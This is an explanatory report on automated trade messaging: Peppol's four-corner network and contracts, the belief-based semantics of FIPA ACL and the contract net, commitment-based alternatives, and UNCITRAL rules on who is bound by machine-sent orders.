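Peppol comes close to that guess. It is a network for electronic invoices, orders and other business documents, and OpenPeppol, a Brussels non-profit association, governs it. Each firm hires a certified service provider, and the providers exchange the documents. OpenPeppol's *Peppol Interoperability Framework* calls this a four-corner model, whose corners are the sender, the sender's provider, the receiver's provider and the receiver.

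Suppose the buyer wants to order 100 pumps from a seller it has never dealt with, and both firms are on Peppol:

1. The buyer passes the order to its own provider, which checks that it follows Peppol's format.
2. The provider asks a central locator which directory holds the seller's entry.
3. The entry lists the documents the seller can receive. If it includes orders, the provider sends this one to the seller's provider.
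4. The seller's provider delivers the order to the seller.

The two firms have exchanged no technical settings and run no tests together, because their providers did that work in advance. A provider must pass Peppol's conformance tests before it may offer the service. It must also sign an agreement with a Peppol Authority, usually a government body, or with OpenPeppol if its country has no authority. It then receives a digital certificate that lets other providers recognise it.

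OpenPeppol's *Peppol Service Provider Agreement* (2022) creates the supervision that the UDDI directory lacked. A provider must verify every customer's identity, have a contract with the customer directly or through an intermediary, and keep the customer's directory information correct. An authority that confirms a breach can publicise it, then suspend the provider, and finally remove it from the network. Providers can charge their own customers whatever they like but may not charge each other for exchanging documents, so a small provider doesn't have to pay each large one to reach its customers.

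A common contract is also easier to change. Amendments need at least 75% of the votes cast by the Peppol Authorities. The new version replaces the old one for every provider, normally after at least six months, and a provider that objects can only leave. A firm with 50 bilateral agreements would have to renegotiate each one to make the same change, though either party to an agreement could refuse.

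Peppol replaces only part of a trading-partner agreement. Authorities have contracts with providers, and providers have contracts with their customers, but the buyer and the seller have no Peppol contract with each other. The customer remains fully responsible for the content of its documents and for "any resulting business commitment". The provider agreement has no rule on whether the buyer or the seller bears the loss if the buyer's software orders 1,000 pumps instead of 100. They need another contract, or the general law, to settle that.

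Firms that connect through Peppol may also not be complete strangers. Governments have promoted Peppol mainly for invoices, and a firm normally invoices a customer who has already bought something. By then the two parties know each other's names and have agreed on a price. Peppol lets them exchange documents without prior technical set-up, which is a smaller achievement than letting two unknown firms trust each other with a first order.

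### Seven million identifiers

*Peppol Network Passes 7 Million Participants* (West, 2026) reports that Peppol had 7,118,671 participant identifiers, the addresses at which participants receive documents, by 30 August 2026. The network had added 1.4 million of them in 30 days, 98% of them in France, which began requiring electronic invoices between businesses on 1 September. Belgium had made such invoices compulsory on 1 January. *89 Prozent der belgischen Unternehmen bei Peppol registriert* (BRF) later reported that, after a slow start, 89% of Belgian firms had registered, according to the finance ministry.

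Those two countries account for about seven in ten of the total. *France Now Has the Highest Number of Peppol Participants* (Fane, 2026) reports that France had passed three million identifiers by 28 August and that Belgium had 2.1 million at the start of that month. Membership is much wider. *Peppol global reach 2026* (Qvalia, 2026), a guide from an e-invoicing company, counts nearly 50 countries and territories in OpenPeppol. The United Kingdom has chosen Peppol as the core network for its own mandate in 2029.

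The timing makes it hard to credit Peppol's growth to its contracts alone. A small firm that would never have adopted EDI to save $18 an invoice will register when the law requires it, much as Chrysler's suppliers adopted X12 when their customer required it. But a mandate needs a network that can add a country's firms without hundreds of thousands of bilateral tests, and the shared rulebook makes that possible. UDDI had neither a mandate nor supervision, so its failure cannot show which mattered more.

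The number of identifiers also overstates Peppol's reach in some ways, because one firm can hold several and a firm that registered to comply with a law may hardly use the network. In Finland, registration and use differ widely between networks. OpenPeppol's *E-Invoicing without borders* counts 13,000 Finnish users in the Peppol directory, with 780,000 transactions a year, or 60 each. Finland's national invoicing network has 370,000 registered companies and carries 325 million transactions, nearly 880 per company. Finnish firms could already reach each other, so Peppol is more useful to them in cross-border trade, where the usual practice has been to send invoices as PDFs.

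## How did FIPA ACL define the meaning of a message?

The Communicative Act Library (FIPA, 2002) defines each of FIPA ACL's 22 message types by what the sender must believe before sending the message and what effect the sender is aiming for. Agents can use these types, such as inform, request and propose, for any subject. EDI standards instead have a separate format for each business document, so a seller's program can tell from the number 850 that it has received an order.

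### From speech acts to message types

The idea comes from the philosophy of language. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin observed that somebody who says "I do" at a wedding is taking part in a marriage, not reporting one. He called such an utterance a performative, because saying the words performs the action. He later extended the point to ordinary statements, concluding that "stating is performing an act" (*John Austin on performative utterances*, a page of excerpts).

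The philosopher John Searle wrote a speech act as F(p), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*. The p is the content, and F is the force, meaning what the speaker does with that content. For example, a speaker can assert that the seller delivers 100 pumps, ask whether that is true, or order the seller to make it true.

Austin also described two ways a speech act can go wrong. It misfires if the speaker lacks the authority to perform it, as when a passer-by tries to name a ship. It is an abuse if the speaker is insincere, as when someone makes a promise without intending to keep it, but the act still counts as a promise. Both failures occur in trade. An employee may order pumps without authority, and a buyer may order them without intending to pay.

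In the early 1990s, a research programme funded by the American defence agency DARPA turned speech acts into message types for software. *An Overview of KQML* (Finin, McKay and Fritzson, 1992) gave an early description of the language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML message consists of a performative wrapped around some content. In an example from *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994), a query about the price of IBM shares has the performative `ask-one`, which requests a single answer, and the content `(PRICE IBM ?price)`. KQML software ignores the content except to find where it begins and ends, so agents can write it in any language they share.

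The draft standard *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language plus example agent policies and architectures* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) reserves about 40 performatives. It defines their meaning by treating every agent as if it managed a store of beliefs and goals, even if the agent is an ordinary database. A `tell` means that a sentence is among the sender's beliefs, and an `achieve` means that the sender wants the receiver to make a sentence true. An agent replies `error` to a message it cannot understand or considers illegal, and `sorry` to one it understands but cannot answer any further.

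These definitions constrain only the sender. Finin and colleagues reasoned that independent agents may have conflicting aims, so the receiver must be free to decide how to respond. They wrote the definitions in English, which they acknowledged is often ambiguous, and left the formal version to a separate paper. FIPA included formal definitions in the standard itself.

### A FIPA message, field by field

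FIPA issued its first call for technology in October 1996 and planned to write specifications during 1997 (FIPA, 1996). One submission, the *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, offered ARCOL, a language based on speech-act theory. By January 1997, FIPA planned to write a library of conversation patterns in ARCOL (FIPA, 1997).

The standards of December 2002 cover the message's fields, the meaning of each act and the order in which agents exchange messages. Suppose the buyer's agent wants bids from five sellers for 100 pumps. Its message could look like this, with invented names and simplified notation:

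| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `performative` | `cfp` | The communicative act, here a call for proposals |
| `sender` | `buyer-agent` | The name of the agent performing the act |
| `receiver` | `seller-1` to `seller-5` | The agents for which the sender intends the message |
| `content` | `(sell pump-p7 100)`, price below 60 | The action the buyer wants, and its condition |
| `language` | `fipa-sl` | The formal language of the content |
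| `ontology` | `pump-trade` | The vocabulary that gives the terms their meaning |
| `protocol` | `fipa-contract-net` | The conversation pattern the message belongs to |
| `conversation-id` | `buyer-agent-4501` | A label that every reply must repeat |
| `reply-by` | 10 December, 17:00 | The latest time for the next message |

The other four fields name a different agent to receive replies, specify the content's encoding, and link a reply to an earlier message.

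The conversation label must be unique worldwide, so that an agent holding several conversations can tell them apart. FIPA suggested combining the sender's unique name with a running number. The deadline is measured by the sender's clock and applies only to the next message, not to the whole negotiation. Agents may leave out a field whose value is clear from the context, but FIPA set no rules for working out the missing value and did not guarantee that such agents could work together.

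The ontology takes up only a single line, but the meaning of a message can depend on it. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent offers to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5. The formal content sets the "price" of "plum" at 5, with no currency and no unit. A program can tell whether $5 buys one box or all 50 only if the `fruit-market` ontology specifies this and both agents use it in the same way.

### The formula for "inform"

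Suppose the seller's agent, *i*, informs the buyer's agent, *j*, that 100 pumps are in stock. If φ stands for "100 pumps are in stock", FIPA's definition reads:

```
<i, inform (j, φ)>
  FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE: B_j φ
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `<i, inform (j, φ)>` | Agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ is true |
| `FP` | The feasibility precondition, which must hold for *i* to perform the act |
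| `RE` | The rational effect, which is the reason for choosing the act |
| `B_i φ` | *i* believes φ |
| `¬`, `∧`, `∨` | Not, and, or |
| `Bif_j φ` | *j* believes φ or believes that φ is false |
| `Uif_j φ` | *j* is unsure, but thinks either φ or its opposite more likely |

The seller's agent must believe that the pumps are in stock, and must not believe that the buyer's agent already has a firm or tentative view on whether they are. Its aim is to make the buyer's agent believe that the pumps are in stock.

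The position of the "not" sign means that the seller's agent does not have to find out what the buyer's agent thinks. If it knows nothing about the buyer's beliefs, it satisfies the condition. The condition matters only when it does have such information. If it believes that the buyer's agent thinks the pumps are probably in stock, it should use `confirm`. If it believes that the buyer's agent thinks they are out of stock, it should use `disconfirm`. If the buyer's agent already believes they are in stock, there is no reason to send anything.

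FIPA used "belief" as a technical term. Agents did not have to store beliefs explicitly, and beliefs could be implicit in the design of a simple database program. A stock system's belief that 100 pumps are available might be a record containing the figure 100. If that record is wrong, the agent still meets the precondition, because the formula requires only that the agent believe the statement.

An agent can use the two halves of the definition to plan its messages. A seller's agent that wants the buyer's agent to believe φ can look for an act with that rational effect, check its preconditions and send the message. On receiving it, the buyer's agent may conclude that the seller's agent believes φ and wants the buyer's agent to believe it too. Whether the buyer's agent then believes φ depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability, so the rational effect may never occur.

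FIPA acknowledged that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but left these cases outside the specification's scope. An agent that sends an `inform` without believing its content violates the definition, but nobody can tell from the message alone. FIPA also stated that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the formal model. These gaps drew lasting criticism, and Chopra (2025), who works on rival methods, calls the semantics "ill-conceived".

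### A request is less than an order

The definition of `request` follows the same plan, with *a* standing for an action, such as the delivery of 100 pumps:

```
<i, request (j, a)>
  FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
  RE: Done(a)
```

`Agent(j, a)` means that *j* performs the action, and `I_j Done(a)` means that *j* intends to get it done. The buyer's agent must therefore believe that the seller is the one who would make the delivery, and must not believe that the seller already intends to make it. The first term, `FP(a)[i\j]`, adds any preconditions of the action that concern the sender's state of mind. If the action is to answer a question, for example, the agent asking must not already have a view on the answer. The rational effect is that the delivery takes place.

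An annex to FIPA's library gives a stricter definition, under which the buyer's agent must positively believe that the seller's agent does not already have the delivery as a goal. An agent that knows nothing about the seller's plans could send the request under the main definition but not under the annex, although FIPA presented the annex as adding nothing new.

The seller's agent is free to ignore the request. FIPA gives the example of Harry asking Sally whether it is raining. Harry can assume that Sally now knows what he wants, but not that she will answer, since she may be busy.

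Both definitions also omit what the sender will do in return. If a seller accepts an EDI purchase order, the buyer normally has to pay. A FIPA `request` expresses only that the buyer's agent wants pumps delivered. To arrange a purchase, agents need a sequence of messages that covers the price and the seller's consent.

### Buying pumps through the contract net

FIPA called such a sequence an interaction protocol. The contract net is the one closest to a purchase. Its inventors were Smith and Davis, and FIPA (2002) added messages for rejecting and confirming a bid. The pump order would go through these steps:

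1. The buyer's agent sends its call for proposals to five sellers, with a deadline of 17:00.
2. Three sellers' agents propose to sell 100 pumps, at $50, $54 and $58 each. A fourth refuses to bid. The fifth sends a proposal at 17:05, which the buyer's agent automatically rejects as late.
3. The buyer's agent accepts the $50 proposal and rejects the other two. It could also have accepted several proposals or none, and it could have chosen by delivery date instead of price.
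4. The chosen seller delivers the pumps, and its agent sends an `inform` to report that it has finished. If the seller cannot complete the delivery, its agent sends a `failure`.

FIPA defined the middle steps, proposal and acceptance, in terms of `inform`. In a proposal, the seller's agent informs the buyer's agent that it will intend to sell 100 pumps at $50 if the buyer's agent comes to intend that it do so. In an acceptance, the buyer's agent informs the seller's agent that it does intend this. The condition is then met, so the seller's agent should now intend to sell.

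But an agent can drop an intention, so an intention is not an obligation. The obligation comes from the protocol's English text, which makes proposals "binding on the Participant". Once the buyer's agent accepts, the seller's agent is committed to perform. No matching sentence commits the buyer to pay. A seller could make payment in advance a condition of its proposal, but if it first had to buy the pumps itself, it would risk not being paid.

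The contract net protocol also requires a seller's agent to answer a call for proposals with a proposal or a refusal, which the formal definition of the call does not. FIPA defined the call as a question, roughly "at what price would you sell me 100 pumps?", and noted that its rational effect was an answer and not a proposal. An agent could therefore satisfy the definition by informing the buyer of a price without offering to sell at it.

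FIPA advised developers to use protocols and warned that relying on the formal meanings alone was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". It had noted in 1997 that protocols also allowed simpler agents, with no formal model of the language, to take part.

A program can take part in a contract net without working out what another agent believes. JADE, a Java toolkit for building FIPA agents, has a component called *ContractNetInitiator* that runs the buyer's side. It sends the call for proposals, collects replies until the deadline and passes each type of reply to code that the programmer has written. If a message does not fit the protocol, such as an `inform` from a seller that has not yet made a proposal, the component passes it to a separate routine. According to the guide to a later JADE add-on, the platform did not explicitly take the semantics of FIPA ACL into account.

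For an agent of this kind, a proposal means whatever the programmer has made the agent do when one arrives. An EDI system treats an 850 in much the same way. The formal definition could still guide the programmer, but the software enforced only the order of the messages.

### Misunderstanding, refusal, failure and cancellation

`not-understood` was the only act that every FIPA agent had to support. An agent sends it when it cannot process a type of message, does not recognise the ontology or was expecting a different message at that point in the protocol. The reply means that the agent has done nothing in response to the message. It includes a reason, which the other agent may not be able to interpret. Like a negative functional acknowledgement in EDI, `not-understood` reports that software could not process a message, but it can also cover unfamiliar vocabulary and unexpected acts, which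 a pure format check does not.

None of FIPA ACL's 22 message types simply confirms that a message was received. If a seller has not answered by the deadline, the buyer's agent cannot tell whether the seller ignored the call for proposals or never received it.

A misunderstanding can also disrupt a deal that is already under way. FIPA says that a `not-understood` message may end the whole exchange and that ending it may void any commitments, but it does not specify when either happens. If the seller's agent has accepted a commitment and then fails to understand a message about the delivery address, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether the sale still stands. FIPA adds that one seller's failure to understand a message need not end the buyer's negotiations with other sellers.

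A `refuse` means that the agent cannot perform the action. In FIPA's example, an agent refuses to reserve a plane ticket because the customer's account has insufficient funds. An agent can also refuse because the requester lacks the privilege to ask for the action, which is the closest the library comes to Austin's point about authority. Formally, the refusing agent denies that the action is feasible. A seller that has the pumps but would rather keep them for a better customer does not fit this definition well, unless its willingness counts as a precondition for the action.

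An agent sends a `failure` when it tried to perform a feasible action and did not succeed. If the seller's lorry breaks down, the seller's agent can report that the delivery did not happen, that it no longer intends to deliver, and what went wrong. The definition does not require a second attempt, a refund or a search for another supplier, so if the buyer still wants pumps, its agent has to start again.

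Finally, the buyer's agent can `cancel` at any point in the contract net. This tells the seller's agent that the buyer no longer intends the action to happen, which is weaker than telling it to stop. FIPA notes that the seller's agent can ignore even a request to stop. Under the protocol for cancelling, the two agents are meant to end the exchange in a way that both find acceptable, and the seller's agent then reports that it has ended or that the cancellation failed. If 40 pumps are already on the road, somebody must pay to bring them back, but FIPA listed the effects of cancelling among the "real world issues" that it did not address.

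### Who owes what when an agent is understood

FIPA's rules for handling problems apply when an agent cannot understand a message, cannot perform an action, or changes its plans. They offer little help when an agent correctly understands a message that is wrong and acts on it.

A firm that wants to recover its loss may not know which agent started the exchange, because the message may have come through a broker. Under FIPA's `proxy` act, one agent asks another, the broker, to pass on a message to suitable receivers. The broker replaces the original sender's name with its own and keeps a record so that it can forward the replies. A seller would therefore see the broker's name on the buyer's request. Whether the broker or the buyer owes the $5,000 depends on agreements and laws outside the specification.

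The protocol's word "binding" has the same limitation. The protocol assigns a commitment to a software agent, which has no money to pay damages, without linking the commitment to a firm. It also specifies no compensation if the commitment is broken. Two firms could add these rules in an EDI-style contract, but their agents would then be trading under a prior agreement, as EDI partners do.

The order for 1,000 pumps shows where the contract net can help. In variant A, the quantity changes from 100 to 1,000 on the way to the seller. None of FIPA's thirteen message fields holds a checksum or a signature, so the seller's agent may not detect the change. But its proposal states the quantity, so the buyer's agent can see that the seller is offering 1,000 pumps and reject the offer. This buyer is better protected than an EDI buyer whose order the seller can accept at once, because the seller isn't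 committed until the buyer's agent accepts the proposal.

In variant B, the clerk types the extra zero into the seller's web form, so there is no buyer's agent to send or check a FIPA message.

In variant C, the buyer's own software sets the quantity at 1,000 pumps, although the firm needs only 100. The buyer's agent calls for proposals to sell 1,000 pumps, receives one and accepts it. As with the 855 in EDI, comparing the reply with the original message does not reveal the error. The acceptance even meets FIPA's test of sincerity, because the agent does intend the seller to supply 1,000 pumps. FIPA's formulas refer to the beliefs and intentions of the two agents and have no term for the firm that the buyer's agent represents.

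## Why did open networks not adopt FIPA ACL?

FIPA ACL was used mainly in research projects and in systems where one developer built all the agents. It had working software and an international test network, but no open market developed in which agents from unrelated firms used it to trade. A lack of commercial demand for such a market was probably a bigger reason than the best-known one, which is that nobody outside an agent could check whether it obeyed the language's formal definitions. That defect was real, but most developers ignored the definitions anyway, and a checkable alternative didn't spread widely either.

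### Working software and a test network

Most developers used toolkits instead of writing FIPA's message handling themselves, and JADE was the toolkit that lasted longest. Telecom Italia's laboratory and the University of Parma started it in July 1998, according to slides from Parma's AOT Lab, and its open-source community dates from February 2000, according to JADE's website. At FIPA meetings in 1999 and 2001, JADE was tested with two other toolkits, FIPA-OS and ZEUS. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) reports that the core functions worked together after minor changes. Poslad was an insider who became FIPA's vice-chair, so his doubts about its prospects are stronger evidence than his praise.

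The European Union's FACTS project tried FIPA's specifications between 1998 and 2000 in travel, electronic trading and broadcasting. The travel team found that FIPA's model reduced the work of connecting separate programs, but the team had trouble passing messages between different vendors' products. Another project, MARINER, used FIPA agents to control the load on telecommunications networks.

Agentcities was the largest trial. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a plan for a worldwide network of permanently running FIPA platforms, each offering services for one real city. The plan began with a backbone of 14 platforms, which a sister project would open to other users. Poslad reports that nearly 150 systems eventually connected. The services were still prototypes when the main project ended in 2003. According to the CORDIS results page, they would be upgraded regularly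 "with new project activity", so the upgrades depended on further projects rather than on paying customers.

FIPA promoted its core specifications to "Standard" in December 2002. FIPA (2001) reserved that status for stable specifications that had passed field trials and that organisations and companies had implemented. The status therefore shows that the software worked, but it doesn't show wide demand among firms. In a 2003 internet survey, Poslad found 80 projects that reported using FIPA. He doesn't say how many were commercial or how many accepted outside agents.

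In March 2005 FIPA's members voted unanimously to join the IEEE, which accepted FIPA that June. According to FIPA's home page, they wanted agent standards to work with ordinary software. The page now describes the organisation as "currently not active". One member, the Università di Bologna, used the new committee to work on standards for the software development process, which had little to do with agents that trade.

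FIPA's specifications remain free to use. JADE's original team has stopped work, but new maintainers have taken over. The original developers wrote in *JADE*, a paper on the project's lessons, that agent technology was not yet mainstream, although researchers and industrial firms used their toolkit. FIPA's work also remains a reference point. In July 2025 the researcher Stefano Mariani complained on a web-standards mailing list that the designers of new agent protocols were recreating what already existed, and he listed FIPA's specifications. Marro (2025) quotes his message in a reply.

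### Four sellers, one message

Suppose a seller's agent informs a buyer's agent that 100 pumps are in stock. Under FIPA's definition of `inform`, the sender must believe what it says. If the agent's belief is whatever its stock record shows, there are four possible cases:

| Seller's stock record | Pumps in the warehouse | Did the agent obey the definition? | Was the message true? |
|---|---|---|---|
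| 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 100 | No | Yes |

The buyer's agent receives the same message every time. If the buyer inspects the warehouse and finds it empty, it learns the message was false but cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie. In the last row, the seller meant to deceive but accidentally told the truth, so nobody has reason to complain.

Wooldridge argued in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), and again in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), that an inspector could not check whether the seller's program complied with FIPA's definition of `inform`, even with its source code. The definition specifies that a program that sends an `inform` must believe the content. To test this, the inspector needs a rule for working out what a program believes, and nobody had such a rule for FIPA's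 beliefs and intentions. The table treats the stock record as the program's belief, but that is only a convention. If the program also keeps a list of damaged goods and distrusts any record more than a week old, it is unclear which of these data make up its belief.

Another obstacle was FIPA's logic, which is so expressive that no general procedure can decide whether a program satisfies a definition written in it. Wooldridge also constructed simpler languages whose definitions refer only to a program's states. A computer can in principle decide the question for these languages, but the problem is co-NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

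*Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* credits the objection to Wooldridge and Munindar Singh, who each published it in 1998. Singh started from the premise that communication is public and beliefs are private. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) pointed out that someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they intended. A shopper who presses "submit" has likewise authorised a charge. Singh concluded that a standard for unrelated firms should define messages by their public effects.

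Defending FIPA, Poslad wrote that developers and users care less about whether software matches a theory than about whether it performs as expected, which they can find out with ordinary tests. This is reasonable for a telephone company whose own agents balance the load on its network, but such tests don't help a buyer choosing among five unknown sellers, because an agent that lies about its stock can pass every test of its messages. Poslad himself considered FIPA's assumption that agents are sincere unrealistic for electronic commerce.

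### A promise from offer to breach

Singh proposed to define each message by the commitments it creates. A commitment has a debtor, who owes something, a creditor, who can claim it, and a context, the group within which the two deal. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, define it as conditional: the debtor must bring about a result if a stated condition comes true. A seller's offer of 100 pumps could create this commitment:

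```
C(seller, buyer,
  buyer pays $5,000 by 5 December,
  seller delivers 100 pumps by 20 December)
```

Anyone who holds the log can then follow the commitment to its end:

| Date | Entry in the log | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | The seller's agent sends the offer | Created, but the seller owes nothing yet |
| 4 December | The bank confirms a payment of $5,000 | The seller now owes 100 pumps |
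| 18 December | The carrier records the delivery | Discharged |
| 21 December | No delivery appears in the log | Breached |

The last two rows are alternatives. If the buyer never pays, the offer lapses on 5 December and neither side has broken a promise. An arbitrator can reach each of these results without asking what either agent believed.

The deadlines are essential because Singh's formula for a promise requires only that the result happen eventually, and no finite log can prove that a seller will never deliver. Fornara and Colombetti, two of Chopra's co-authors, therefore attach a time interval to the content of each commitment. The log also needs evidence from outside the conversation. If the seller's agent reports a delivery and the buyer's agent denies it, the arbitrator will want the carrier's receipt.

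In this example the buyer takes the risk of paying first. A matching commitment, under which the buyer pays if the seller delivers, would not share that risk, because each side would have to perform only after the other, and both could wait forever without a breach. One of them must go first, or a third party must hold the money.

Singh treated broken commitments as a normal possibility. A "metacommitment", a commitment about other commitments, can specify what an agent owes if it breaks one, such as a refund within five days. FIPA's contract net has no such remedy when a seller fails to deliver.

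Singh defined `inform` in the same way: the sender commits to the truth of its statement. In the stock example, a seller with an empty warehouse has broken this commitment, whether it lied or made a mistake. The buyer may be able to find out what was in the warehouse, and doesn't need to know what the seller's agent believed. Singh also included a commitment to be sincere, but conceded that other agents generally cannot check it, although contradictory statements may reveal a lie. A commitment log also does not protect against a mistaken order. If the buyer's software promises to pay for 1,000 pumps by mistake, the log still records that promise.

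### Repairs to the language

In 1999, Wooldridge proposed a repair that replaced belief with a technical notion of knowledge. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true whenever the agent has the same memory and is at the same point in its program. Suppose the stock record shows 100 pumps both before and after a thief empties the shelves. The agent's state is identical at both times, so by this definition it never knew that the pumps were there, and its `inform` broke the rule even before the theft. An inspector could try to prove that an agent follows this rule, but the definition is stricter than most traders would accept. The proof would also require access to the program, which a seller is unlikely to give its customers. Wooldridge offered the language only as a proof of concept. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* is narrower and specifies how agents written in one language,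 AgentSpeak, process each message. This makes the meaning precise for those agents, but an open network has to accept agents written in any language.

Pitt and Mamdani, who had worked with FIPA's language in the MARINER project, wanted the standard to focus on conversation patterns. They argued that a message's meaning depends on its context, which a protocol supplies. On this view, an `accept-proposal` means whatever the protocol allows and requires at that point in the conversation. An observer can check from the log whether agents follow the protocol. For example, a seller breaks the contract net protocol if it answers a call for proposals by reporting that it has finished the job.

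Singh objected that a protocol of this kind specifies only the order of the messages. The designers could replace "propose" and "accept" with two nonsense words, and the same sequences would still be valid. Someone reading the log could tell that the seller's agent replied at the right time with an allowed word, but not that the seller owes anybody 100 pumps. The objection applies only partly to FIPA's own protocols because their English text describes some duties, but software cannot check duties described only in English.

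FIPA considered changing its definitions. In about 2001, it invited proposals based on public facts instead of mental states, and the philosopher Andrew Jones presented one in which shared conventions give messages their meaning. Jones and Artikis recall that some key FIPA members were enthusiastic, but FIPA did not follow up and kept its belief-based definitions.

By 2013 Chopra and his eight co-authors agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems. Several of them had spent years developing the alternatives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a verdict from FIPA's users would have been. They also disagreed about commitments:

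- Dignum objected that a commitment does not determine what an agent will do. Chopra replied that it only supplies the standard for judging the agent, and that any penalty is a separate matter.
- Bentahar pointed out that an agent could fulfil every commitment by unauthorised means, so an empty list of debts does not prove good conduct.
- Jones and Artikis doubted that stating a fact is a form of promising. They thought that negotiation and voting might also need rules about who has the power to do what.

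Messages that cross in transit cause a more practical problem. Suppose the seller's agent withdraws its offer just as the buyer's agent sends the payment. The buyer logs the payment before the withdrawal, and the seller logs them in the reverse order. The two firms can then correctly apply the same definition to their own logs and disagree about whether the seller owes any pumps. Chopra and Singh published rules in 2009 to prevent such disagreements. Their group has since added a protocol language called BSPL and tools for programming agents with it in Python, which Chopra recommended in 2025 to the designers of new AI agents.

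### Weighing the explanations

The unverifiable definitions were probably not the main obstacle, since most developers left them out. Poslad reports that developers usually relied on informal meanings taken from the conversation, and Chopra and colleagues note that JADE never implemented the formal ones. A firm that chose JADE in 2003 could exchange FIPA messages without proving anything about beliefs, yet no open market appeared. Commitment-based languages removed the defect, but in 2013 their own advocates called the impact of their research "somewhat muted". The evidence from these languages is imperfect, because nobody had built the software that would have made commitments easy to use.

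The definitions put some developers off. The FACTS broadcasting team reported that ordinary programmers found the model of beliefs and intentions complex and often couldn't tell an intention from a desire in their own code. This suggests that the definitions were hard to use, but it doesn't show that firms avoided FIPA ACL because they couldn't verify a stranger's sincerity.

Agents using FIPA ACL also needed shared vocabularies, or ontologies, which FIPA left each industry to write. In 2007 Poslad expected widespread agreement on them to take at least another decade. Before five pump makers could answer the same call for proposals, they would have to agree on how to describe a pump. But EDI users needed similar agreements, and their industry bodies did the work because members exchanged thousands of orders a year. It is therefore hard to tell how much the work of writing ontologies held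 back FIPA ACL, and how much the cause was too little trade to justify that work.

Web services offered developers a simpler option than FIPA ACL, which had 22 message types. Most web interactions needed only a request and a reply, or a notification. FIPA's larger set had the advantage that agents could use the same `refuse` or `failure` message in any application. But FIPA's early specifications required a transport method that suited private networks and worked poorly through firewalls, and FIPA had to add alternatives later. Poslad conceded that the mainstream standards bodies had more resources and worked from "actual versus perceived needs". Finin and colleagues wrote in *Research Directions in Multiagent Systems* that service-oriented systems had put many ideas from agent research into practice, which suggests that developers adopted those ideas without adopting FIPA ACL.

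This explains what developers used instead of FIPA ACL better than it explains why unrelated firms did not let their software find each other and trade. Web services were simpler than FIPA ACL, but they did not lead firms to do this either, and UDDI, the public directory of web services, failed.

Several pieces of indirect evidence suggest that demand was weak. Research projects ran the main FIPA trials, and the best-documented commercial backer was a group of five telecoms companies that promoted JADE for mobile services. The spread of EDI shows that companies wanted automated ordering, but EDI users mostly traded with partners they already knew. A factory that buys pumps from the same supplier every month has little reason to send a call for proposals to strangers.

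Demand may have been weak because the agents had limited abilities. Most JADE agents followed scripts that a programmer had written, so they had no use for definitions meant to help an agent plan what to say. According to Poslad, agents that composed their own conversations needed so much computation that developers often avoided the approach, and reasoning about beliefs could be computationally intractable. A sensible firm also would not let a scripted agent choose an unfamiliar supplier and spend $5,000.

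Weak agents and difficult definitions could each explain why developers ignored the formal meanings, and the available evidence does not show which was responsible. Testing these explanations would have required giving capable agents FIPA's definitions, or giving simple agents a well-supported commitment language, and seeing whether firms used them. Nobody ran either trial on a commercial scale before interest in FIPA faded.

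## Who is bound by a message that no person reviewed?

A firm that runs an automatic ordering system is normally responsible for the orders it sends, even if no employee reviewed them. The 1996 Model Law attributes such a message to the person who programmed the system or had it programmed. The 2005 Convention adds that a court may not reject a contract merely because it was formed by machines without human review. Once a state has enacted these rules, they apply even between firms that have no trading-partner agreement. The rules establish whose order it was, but whether the buyer can escape a mistaken order depends on other law.

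### From model contracts to a draft law

In 1991, UNCITRAL's secretariat studied 12 interchange agreements and guidelines, found that such texts were often incomplete and incompatible, and suggested a standard agreement for worldwide trade. The member states thought this premature, according to UNCITRAL (1999), because the European Commission and UN/ECE were already working in the field. They preferred to start on a set of basic legal rules.

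Even a better contract could not have bound people who had not signed it. UNCITRAL pointed to tax and accounting laws that require written records, because the public authority that enforces them is not a party to the agreement. Cargo raises the same problem, because goods often change owners at sea and each new owner needs rights against the carrier but may never have joined the first owner's network. Two firms also could not contract out of a mandatory rule requiring signed paper, and it was uncertain how much weight a court would give some of their clauses.

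In 1992 UNCITRAL gave the drafting to a working group that had just finished a model law on bank transfers. The group began with EDI. *Harmonised Global Interchange?* (Heinrich, 1995) describes a draft that might still have become a convention. An earlier version made each party liable for damage caused directly by its failure to follow the rules, and for damage involving any network company it hired. The drafters dropped that article, and the final Model Law has no general rule on damages.

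The draft law was still titled "Electronic Data Interchange (EDI) and Related Means of Communication" when delegates met for the last session. According to UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (1996), they changed this to "Electronic Commerce" because they worried that the old title would suggest the law covered only highly automated systems.

The law's rules on form are mandatory, and they let a data message replace a paper document if it performs the same function. For example, a message can count as "writing" if people can consult it later. The rules on sending and receiving messages resemble the clauses of a trading-partner agreement. Firms may change these rules by contract, but the rules apply by default where the contract has gaps or where there is no contract.

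### Whose message is it?

Article 11 lets firms make and accept offers by data message, and a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because it was formed that way. UNCITRAL explains that some countries doubted such contracts because there was no paper and because computers might generate the messages without immediate human intervention, which made it hard to tell what the parties had intended. The wording of article 11 directly addresses only the lack of paper, because it forbids objections to the medium.

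Article 13 addresses part of the second doubt by deciding whose message it is. UNCITRAL based it on a rule in the bank-transfer law about the duties of a person who sends a payment order. For an order in the buyer's name, it works as follows:

| Situation | May the seller treat the order as the buyer's? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sent it | Yes | None |
| A person with authority to act for the buyer sent it | Yes | Agency law decides whether the person had authority |
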